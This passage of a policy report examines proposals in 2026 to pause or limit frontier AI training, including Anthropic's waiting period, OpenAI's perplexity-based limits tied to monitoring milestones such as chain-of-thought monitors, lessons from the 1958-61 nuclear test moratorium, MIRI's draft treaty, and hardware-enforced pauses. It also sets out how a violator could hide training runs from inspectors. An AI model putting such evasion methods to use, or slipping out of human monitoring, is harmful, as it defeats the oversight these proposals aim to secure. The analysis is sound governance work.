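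Lifland is more enthusiastic about the waiting period. In its modelling, his group assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous. It estimates that a 60 to 90-day wait would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The second delay is longer because each subsequent model also arrives and starts contributing later. The group estimates the effect of Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay at only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

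All these figures are medians with wide uncertainty, but they help in judging what American companies would lose under a law that binds only them. If their lead over China is six to twelve months, as Amodei estimates, a two-month delay would use up between a sixth and a third of it. Each company would at least know that its American rivals had to wait too.

Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard and leave most stricter state rules in place. He also wants companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz supports both points but doubts that risk assessments would achieve much alone, because a company could write one document for the regulator and follow another. He says Anthropic already has a separate framework for California's SB-53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

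### OpenAI's limits on intelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman explaining that the limits could rise as people gained confidence in safety measures and as human abilities grew.

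Developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing.

Pachocki had proposed a way to measure these thresholds eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability, p, to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The average of −ln p over all n tokens is the log-perplexity, or loss:

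L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Perplexity is e raised to the power L, and lower values mean better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports OpenAI's figures of about 0.99 for the log-perplexity of GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then to 47. Small improvements in prediction have therefore come with very large changes in what models can do. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be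 testing for them.

That is an argument for setting a limit before anyone can identify the danger beyond it. Pachocki proposes that developers commit not to cross common limits until their ability to monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He considers this urgent because AI could set off a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

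A limit on perplexity would apply directly to training. Engineers can measure loss during pretraining, so a company could stop a run as it approached the limit instead of discovering a dangerous ability afterwards. But according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), the post also concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity. A company could therefore stay within the limit in pretraining and still build a much more dangerous model through reinforcement learning. This is probably why Pachocki would combine perplexity with other measurements.

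Developers also use different test data, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its own private code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, still thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing but prefers it to compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

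OpenAI has said less about how the limits would work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Altman and Brockman's essay also gives governments no specific role and does not explain where the first limit would lie or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

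Leaving governments out creates a legal problem as well as a practical one. Felstead thinks a direct agreement between companies not to build models beyond a certain point is the kind of arrangement most exposed to antitrust law. The two companies' plans could be combined, however. Amodei has welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure, and the agency he proposes could use it to set legal thresholds.

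### Congress in December 2026

In early December, AI safety legislation in Congress was largely stalled. Democrats had won both chambers in the November elections and were due to take over in January. Their leaders had joined calls for a bill, but Stanton expected the White House to be unreceptive. If Trump vetoed a bill, its supporters would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto.

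Lawmakers were negotiating to add the three export bills, which Amodei and OpenAI support, to a defence bill that had to pass before the end of 2026. The export bills would ban Blackwell sales, require closer tracking of Nvidia's chips abroad and restrict the chipmaking equipment that China can buy, but none would limit training by an American company.

Some members of Congress want to go much further than Amodei. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar argues that slowing down is not enough if the result is still AI that people can't control. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

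### Who would benefit from a law, and who would control the regulator?

Some critics accuse Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to protect itself instead of the public. David Sacks has made this accusation since 2025, and in August 2026 he said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences (Fortune, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that someone with so much money at stake in AI deserves some scepticism when he calls for aggressive regulation.

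The best evidence for this view is Hot Air's report that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of compute. Training today's frontier models takes about 10²⁷, a hundred times as much, and the laws in California and New York start at 10²⁶. A threshold that low could impose audits on companies far behind the frontier, which have less revenue to pay for them. Hot Air also argues that most people qualified to do the audits belong to a safety movement with close ties to Anthropic.

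Amodei told his critics in August that Anthropic tries to propose measures that slow the frontier companies, including itself. The waiting period is such a measure, because it most burdens the companies with the most capable models and doesn't affect a start-up that has none. UA.News cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who says that real regulatory capture tends to happen over years and behind closed doors, while the argument over AI is taking place in public.

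A company can profit from a rule that also protects the public, so the accusation about motives can't settle whether a rule is good. The complaint about the threshold is more useful, and Congress could address it by raising the threshold. Congress could address the complaint about auditors by having the government choose and pay them.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, is more worried about the regulator. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never explains who would control the officials with the power to stop it. The order that took Fable 5 offline lends his objection some support, because officials acted within about a day and published no technical finding.

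Le Pogam overstates his case a little, because Amodei does ask for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions, though Amodei leaves Congress to define it. Lifland expects disputed judgements whatever the process, and sees many huge problems with giving the government this power. He would still do so, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. Rasser's proposed procedure includes an expiry date and published findings, which would at least limit how long a bad decision could last.

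### Pause first or negotiate first?

Amodei called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", and only one of his reasons, the danger that authoritarian states would get ahead, would disappear if every country paused together. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, which would show whether he objects to pausing itself or only to pausing while others continue.

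The AI Futures Project wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown in the United States alone can't be enough. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and the United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race on, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without letting China win.

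China's reaction in September supports part of this argument. Amodei's essay didn't require the United States to give anything up, so Chinese officials could dismiss it as a trick to keep China behind. They would find it harder to dismiss a pause that was shrinking the American lead every week.

But China could keep training while it talked. If the American lead is six to twelve months and Chinese companies keep advancing at their present pace, six months of talks would use up between half and all of the lead, and China would have a reason to prolong them. Lifland proposes resuming training if the talks fail, but it may take months to tell a failed negotiation from a slow one. Mowshowitz worries less about this because he doubts that China would push the frontier much further by itself.

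The disagreement therefore depends largely on how long an agreement would take and how quickly China would catch up in the meantime. If an agreement took two or three months, the signal might be worth the lost time. If it took years, the United States would have to resume training long before an agreement was reached, or accept that it had given up its lead for nothing. Either way, someone would have to order American companies to stop before China had promised anything, and Trump has refused much smaller steps.

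## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

From the autumn of 1958 until September 1961, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing a treaty. They stopped first and negotiated afterwards, as in the AI pause that Lifland wants. Weapons designers use nuclear tests to learn whether a device works, so a country that gives up testing can keep its existing weapons but will struggle to develop new ones.

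### How the moratorium began

The three countries carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a history published with declassified American documents. Radioactive fallout alarmed people around the world, especially after a 15-megaton American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to stop testing, partly to improve his country's image, but the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons programme, wanted to continue.

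At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear testing unilaterally. Eisenhower wrote in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958) that the announcement seemed "peculiar" just after a test series of unprecedented intensity, and that Moscow had kept the right to resume if the United States went ahead with tests it had already planned. That August, Cumming suggested in *Memorandum From Cumming (INR) to John Foster Dulles* that Moscow was exploiting a normal interval between its tests. Sceptics raised the same doubt about Anthropic's six-week delay.

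Eisenhower, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed to ask scientists whether they could detect tests. Experts from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and studied how to detect tests from radioactive debris in the air, sound waves, seismic waves and electromagnetic signals. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or how the controlling organisation would decide when to send inspectors.

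On 22 August, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) to withhold tests for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He would then renew the suspension each year if the agreed inspection system was working and other arms control talks were making progress. His officials had also considered nine months, but Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records the objection that with this shorter period, the United States would seem to be stopping only until it was ready for its next test series.

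All three countries rushed to test in September and October. Negotiations opened on 31 October, and the United States stopped before finishing its test series, but the Soviet Union continued testing into November. Eisenhower announced in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that these tests released him from his offer, but that he would keep to it for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped. If his conditional pledge had lapsed automatically at the first breach, the moratorium would have ended within days.

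### Why the negotiators could not agree on inspection

Eisenhower had made his offer quickly, and within months his own government was questioning its technical basis. In January 1959 the Americans told the other delegations that new data showed underground tests were much harder to distinguish from earthquakes than previously thought. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared the Soviets would see this as "a breach of faith", and they did refuse to reopen the experts' findings. Burr and Montford explain that the new analysis was wrong because the US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. The Air Force's work was so secret that the mistake took several years to come to light.

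American critics of the moratorium also found a theoretical way to cheat. Albert Latter of RAND calculated that a country could muffle an underground test by exploding the bomb in a huge cavern. A 10-kiloton test would need a cavern of about a million cubic metres, costing $2 million to $4 million. Many officials doubted that anyone would dig one, but the theory survived scientific scrutiny.

By the summer of 1960, the two sides were arguing over how many inspections to allow. The Americans and British wanted 20 a year in the Soviet Union, enough to visit about a fifth of the unidentified seismic events above an agreed magnitude. The Soviets offered three. If ten of 100 such events in a year were secret tests and inspectors chose at random, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of visiting at least one test site with 20 inspections, and about a 27 per cent chance with three. A single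 secret test would be much harder to catch, with chances of 20 and 3 per cent, but developing a weapon usually takes several tests.

Inspectors would also have had to recognise a test site when they reached one, and Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American negotiators, thought they had little chance of doing so. Khrushchev objected to inspectors for a different reason, later writing that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. A government could therefore have a reason to keep inspectors out even if it intended to comply with a test ban.

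The negotiators came close to a treaty in the spring of 1960, when they agreed on an outline that would ban all but small underground tests and place a moratorium on those. The leaders might have settled the remaining issues at the Paris summit, but it collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

### What held the moratorium together

The United States and Britain extended their original pledge by two months, to the end of 1959, and Time reported that the Soviet Union had promised not to resume testing until another country did. On 29 December, in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), Eisenhower declared that the United States would be free to resume testing but would announce any decision to do so in advance, and that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. The United States made no promise beyond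 this advance notice for the last 20 months of the moratorium.

The moratorium survived largely because neither side wanted the blame for ending it. *Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations (Stevenson)* (1961) quotes India's warning that any state resuming tests would be "primarily responsible" for the consequences. In the State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders had probably been waiting for the United States to resume testing first. Breaking the moratorium first did carry a reputational penalty. *Memorandum from Battle to Bundy, April 27* (1962) reports that other countries took the American atmospheric tests more calmly partly because Moscow had broken the moratorium first.

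Public pledges had this force because other countries could detect atmospheric tests, so no government could secretly conduct them while claiming to abstain. But Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, told Kennedy in April 1961 that detecting a small underground test would be a "matter of luck". Some American officers suspected that the Soviets were testing secretly, but the government did not know whether they were.

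The Americans also thought they could safely stop testing. In March 1958, a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had concluded that the United States should be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year. A lead makes a freeze easier to accept, but it also gives the other side more to gain by ending it.

The moratorium had no legal force and no inspectors. After 1959 it also had no agreed end, so it was a halt as this report defines the term for AI training. Eisenhower's officials acknowledged in 1960 that he couldn't commit his successor to continue it. The moratorium also didn't bind countries outside it, and France tested its first bomb in February 1960.

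### Who prepared to resume?

On 5 July 1961, Khrushchev mentioned plans to resume testing to Chen Yi, China's deputy premier (Wilson Center, *Record of a conversation between N. S. Khrushchev and Chen Yi*, 1961). He announced the decision that month at a Kremlin meeting, where only the physicist Andrei Sakharov openly objected (American Institute of Physics, *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*). Neither side had proved that the other had cheated when the moratorium ended, but the Soviet military wanted to test new weapons and Khrushchev was in a confrontation with the West over Berlin.

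The Soviet government announced on 30 August, Washington time, that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. American sensors detected the explosion almost at once. President John F. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place ten days later.

Kennedy accused the Soviets of using the negotiations as cover. In *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), an address released by the White House, he said they had prepared secretly for many months before carrying out more than 40 tests in two months. The intelligence analysts also believed that the Soviets had been preparing their test sites for many months, but only as a contingency, and that the decision to test probably came in late July. Khrushchev's conversation with Chen Yi suggests that he decided somewhat earlier, while his diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. But the same work at a test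 site could serve either as a precaution in case the moratorium failed or as part of a plan to break it.

The United States had made some preparations too. *Hydronuclear Experiments*, by Thorn and Westervelt, describes work at Los Alamos during the moratorium that was meant to find safety problems in existing weapons and in some cases released a slight amount of nuclear energy. The State Department's *August 1961*, a list of government documents, records that Kennedy approved larger laboratory experiments on 7 August and that his national security adviser asked the AEC for a standby test plan the next day. In *Memorandum from Dean to McCloy, August 18*, Dean, the chief American negotiator, recommended that the president privately order preparations and announce nothing while Dean was in Geneva.

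Neither side had promised to stop preparing for new tests, but the Soviets were much better prepared to resume. Kennedy wanted the first American test to be larger than the first Soviet one, which was about 100 kilotons, but the American test yielded 2.6 kilotons. The United States did not resume atmospheric testing until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union.

The Soviets gained less from their head start than the public alarm suggested. Time's *The Atom The Grimmest Meeting* described a top-secret review of the Soviet tests as unhappy reading, but Kennedy told the public that the tests had not in themselves given the Soviet Union superiority. He worried more about what another series might achieve if the United States made no progress. *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament* records his science adviser's report that the AEC's chairman was not too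 worried by the Soviet gains either.

The greater damage from the moratorium's collapse was to trust. Kennedy vowed "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He also rejected the idea of stopping again while staying ready to test. He argued that leading scientists would not keep preparing an experiment that might never take place.

### What the 1963 treaty settled

Kennedy's vow still allowed some agreements without inspectors. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, and each country relied on its own instruments to detect violations. The United States still insisted on inspectors to verify any ban on underground tests. In the final talks on a complete ban, it asked for eight to ten inspections a year and Kennedy was privately willing to accept five, but the Soviets would not go above three. The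 treaty therefore left underground testing legal.

The treaty replaced the informal pledges with a legal duty, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. It ended atmospheric testing by the three countries that had negotiated it. But as Burr and Montford point out, it also helped the arms race continue by making underground tests routine. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980.

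### How a training run differs from a nuclear test

An atmospheric test could be detected from another continent. A training run is harder to detect, because a data centre training a model looks much like one serving customers. In that respect it resembles a small underground test, which could pass for an earthquake. By 1963 the three governments had still not agreed on how to ban such tests, and the United States, Britain and Russia did not sign a treaty against all tests until 1996. Inspectors did learn to tell some nuclear weapons apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a neutron detector that distinguished two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, and argues that AI has no comparable way to reveal harmful behaviour in advance. Verifying a training halt requires less, because inspectors need to know only whether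 a run is taking place. They also have more time than with an explosion, because a run lasts weeks or months and can still be stopped if it is discovered early.

Governments owned the nuclear weapons programmes, so Eisenhower could stop American tests over the objections of the Atomic Energy Commission. Companies own frontier training runs, and an American president has no clear legal power to stop them. For an agreement between the United States and China to hold, rival companies in each country would also have to comply. But a company can stop without waiting for its government, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

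Preparing during a pause is probably worth more in AI than in nuclear testing. Kennedy complained that his scientists could learn nothing more from the 1958 atmospheric test data. During a ban on large training runs, AI researchers could still try out new algorithms in small ones, while chips and data centres improved. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries. In the model, as compute grows, a country that cheats needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, which leaves the other less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can last until month 18.9. Verified safety research on both sides extends that to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but all are shorter than the 34 months the nuclear moratorium lasted.

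The events of 1961 also complicate the earlier calculation that a cheating developer gains until its rival finds out and resumes. The Americans found out about the Soviet tests at once but took almost eight months to respond in kind. A developer that kept a checkpoint, idle chips and its staff could respond much faster, which would make cheating less attractive to its rivals. But those rivals might see its readiness as a plan to break the pause. A training agreement could reduce this suspicion by listing the preparations it allows, which the nuclear moratorium never did.

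The comparison is weakest on how much damage a single breach could do. Kennedy expected the Soviets to spend two or three years learning from their 1961 tests. A newly trained model can be useful immediately, including for building its successor, so a rival might not get a second chance to respond. Kluth argues in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that repeated dealings helped to stabilise the Cold War, but that nothing about AI is stable. Gibbons (2026) goes further in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, arguing that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

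Another difference that makes an AI pause easier to sustain is that a developer may have reason to stop even if its rivals continue, because a badly controlled model can harm the company that trains it, as OpenAI discovered. The main military reason to stop a rival's nuclear tests was what the rival might do with the resulting weapons.

Fallout gave the public a visible reason to oppose nuclear testing, and the 1963 treaty removed most of the fallout without stopping weapons development. Governments could make the same mistake with AI if they banned only large pretraining runs, which are the easiest to notice. Developers could then move their effort into reinforcement learning and better algorithms, much as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground.

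## Proposed international agreements to stop large training runs

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group concerned mainly about superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would restrict AI research as well as training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles, under which the United States and China would stop developing more capable AI and press other countries to do the same. The researchers admit that the political will doesn't exist, but the draft is specific enough to show what the two countries' leaders would have to give up to make a halt binding.

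Much of the draft concerns verification, because neither government would trust the other to comply. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims that verification might cover, including the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests and the uses of a finished model. A halt depends mainly on checking training runs.

### What the draft forbids

The draft bans any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer has to submit its code and give supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must then approve the run in writing. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

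Scher and colleagues set the upper limit on training compute slightly below the amount used for near-frontier models of August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Today's frontier runs use about a thousand times the compute limit.

People could keep using existing models but could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train one further. That limit includes reinforcement learning, so developers couldn't simply shift effort from pretraining to later stages. It doesn't cover inference-time reasoning, in which a finished model runs for longer on each answer. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that the shift towards such methods threatens rules based on the scale of pretraining. Scher and colleagues share this concern, which is one reason they want an agreement soon.

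The United States and China would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body would run the monitoring, and its director could change a threshold immediately if waiting were dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Like the temporary order Rasser proposes, this rule would let officials act quickly without committing their governments for long.

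### Registering the chips

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training only if they know where the chips are. The draft counts chips in units of Nvidia's H100, which can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, move it to a declared site if necessary, and submit a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers. It would then have to update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

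Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. In the United States this would need new legislation, as the chemical weapons treaty did, and the government might have to compensate owners.

Inspectors could install cameras at the declared sites, measure electricity and heat, and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. Training with current methods needs much faster connections between chips than running models for customers does, so requiring slow cables could prevent training while still allowing customer use. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

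The technical body would also track new chips from the factory, and any factory it couldn't monitor would have to stop making them. Tracking new chips is easier than finding those already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

### Limits on research

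Scher and colleagues also propose restricting research, because better algorithms could cancel out a limit on compute. The restrictions would cover methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would classify each restricted topic as either prohibited or permitted under monitoring. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue.

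To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in former AI companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. A secret programme that recruited many of them would probably attract attention. But Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might go unnoticed.

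The research limits may also be hard to defend in an American court. Their closest precedent is the rule that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, including people outside government. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule violates freedom of speech.

### Inspections, breaches and withdrawal

A government that suspected a breach would first ask the suspected country for an explanation, due within five days. If the explanation didn't settle the matter, the government could request a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision, and could face up to 20 such inspections a year, the same number the United States and Britain wanted in the Soviet Union in 1960. Governments would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

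The inspections have a serious weakness. Each one needs the Council's consensus, so China and the United States, the only two founding members, could each block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would arouse suspicion, however, and each country would still have its own intelligence services. The draft also forbids either country to interfere with the other's satellites and other remote sensing. Even so, the right to inspect is much weaker against these two countries, which matter most, than against countries outside the Council.

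If the Council finds that a country has breached the agreement, it can demand closer monitoring, order the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, governments may sabotage a project, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. They must say publicly what they are targeting and what would make them stop.

The agreement has no end date. A country can leave on 12 months' notice, but it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment before it leaves. If it complies, it would no longer have the means to carry out the prohibited training runs. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as a kill switch that would let each country permanently disable the other's clusters.

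### How large a cluster could hide a forbidden run?

The time a training run takes equals its total compute divided by the product of the number of chips and the useful speed of each chip. The table shows how long a party violating the agreement would need if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's maximum.

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
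|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 79 years | 290 days |
| 16 | about 500 years | 5 years |

To prevent anyone from secretly completing a 10²⁶ FLOP training run within a year, inspectors would have to find every cluster of about 8,000 chips or more. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find centres of around 10,000 chips. They are unsure about centres of 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A hidden cluster of 8,000 chips is therefore near the limit of what governments can probably detect.

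The draft's own limit is much harder to enforce. About 80 chips could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run within a year, and inspectors might well miss them. At first this would matter little, because the resulting model would probably be weaker than those already on sale. The low limit mainly provides a safety margin as algorithms improve.

That margin could shrink quickly. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The cluster that inspectors must find would then shrink from 8,000 chips to about 2,600 after one year, 900 after two, 300 after three and 100 after four. To keep forbidding the same abilities, governments would have to lower a 10²⁶ limit to about 4 × 10²⁴ after three years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates as high as sixtyfold a year, which would reduce the 8,000 chips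 to about 130 in a single year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

A violator might also divide the training among many sites. Five hundred clusters of 16 chips would supply the necessary 8,000, and each would be small enough to escape registration. The draft counts chips working together over a network as one cluster, and limits the memory in an unregistered cluster to make such training harder. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for unusual data traffic, though a skilled violator might disguise it.

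Smaller clusters have to stay hidden for longer because their training runs take longer. If each month brought a 5 per cent chance of discovery, a one-month run would have a 95 per cent chance of escaping detection, and a run of nine and a half months would have about a 61 per cent chance. Whistleblowers could raise the monthly chance of discovery, but governments can't count on catching every run.

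The 120-day registration period is also a risk. The training ban would apply from the first day, but in that time a developer with 100,000 undeclared chips could complete a run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Scher and colleagues mention a staged alternative in which the largest data centres would be declared within 10 days. This would first cover the sites where a fast breach is possible, but it might give governments more opportunity to hide smaller clusters.

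### Building the halt into the hardware

Inspectors catch a breach only after it has begun. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that would prevent breaches. The chips in its "Compute Pause Button" might have a built-in cap on FLOP, stop working unless their licence is renewed, or connect only to a fixed set of other chips. Governments would also register chips and their buyers, control exports and set production quotas. The paper compares the technical limits to payroll tax, which an employer withholds before paying wages.

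A panel of experts would regularly revise the compute threshold, and officials could lower it when a new model matched an older one's test results with less compute. If a model needed only a third as much, for example, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP might fall to about 3 × 10²⁴. The tests would help set the threshold but would not trigger the pause, because a model may have dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test.

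A cap on cluster size would not be enough to stop large training runs, because a cluster under the cap could still complete one. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a cap of 10²⁰ operations per second as an example from regulatory proposals, which is roughly the maximum speed of 100,000 H100s. A cluster a tenth of that size could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. The hardware would therefore have to count the operations in each run, and such controls aren't ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip controls able to resist covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Stopping training before then would still require inspectors.

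In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed ending production of chips that can train frontier models. They call this a "hardwired pause". Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, describe it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which can run a finished model but restrict operations needed to train a new one. Manufacturers could also restrict the chips to approved models. The pause might last about ten years.

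Governments would register and monitor existing training chips, then phase them out once enough inference-only chips were available. Fithian expects the register to be fairly complete because companies report expensive equipment to the tax authorities to reduce their tax bills. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday add in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that cheating would be hard to hide, because training a model well beyond OpenAI's Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The cheat would have to pretend all that time that the chips were serving customers.

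A country would need longer to break out of the agreement under the hardwired pause than under the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning existing chips and chip factories, and thought a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because monitored chips could still do useful work. Inference-only chips could do much of that work, and a country that broke the agreement would have to restart production of training chips.

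Limits on hardware alone probably can't sustain the pause for ten years. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, they would become about 59,000 times more efficient over the decade, and a run that now needs 100,000 chips could then use two. Progress would probably slow, though, without large runs to test new ideas. The English version of the op-ed, published by Mint, makes the length of the pause depend on gains in training efficiency. A full ten-year pause would probably also require limiting research or removing almost every training chip.

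### How governments could lose the ability to stop training

All these plans assume that governments can still find most of the chips and that nobody has yet trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, argues that both conditions may fail before leaders decide to act. He identifies 15 developments that would make a halt harder, and considers five almost impossible to reverse and six others difficult to undo.

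Hidden chips would make an international agreement to stop large training runs harder to enforce. Smuggled chips leave no reliable sales records, and governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips in secret. A determined government could recover some of these chips, but algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse because nobody can make researchers forget what they have learned.

A dangerous model would be hard to eliminate once trained. Training it may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Its weights might fill about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and its owner could never prove that every copy was gone. Governments would therefore have to monitor every small cluster capable of running it, whereas before training they could have concentrated on the large ones.

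Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to build a catastrophic successor. Scher and colleagues did not think the models of August 2025 were obviously capable of this. Since then, Claude has become a main contributor to building its successors. That makes it less safe to assume that inspectors need to watch only training, although it doesn't show that current models could produce a catastrophic successor.

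The forum post *AI breakout time* gives another reason to pause early. Existing models speed up the development of better ones, so the more capable they are when a pause begins, the less time a violator needs to reach a dangerous level and the less time inspectors have to discover the breach.

Governments could preserve the option to stop large training runs later without stopping any now. Scher and colleagues recommend tracking chips now, keeping chipmaking in a few countries, developing chip controls and refraining from building secret data centres. They also recommend a hotline between Washington and Beijing, which the White House announced in September 2026.

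A president who already had a register of chips and reliable ways to monitor them could wait for stronger evidence before ordering a halt. Without these, the president might have to act much earlier on weaker evidence, or order operators to switch off their chips until inspectors were ready.

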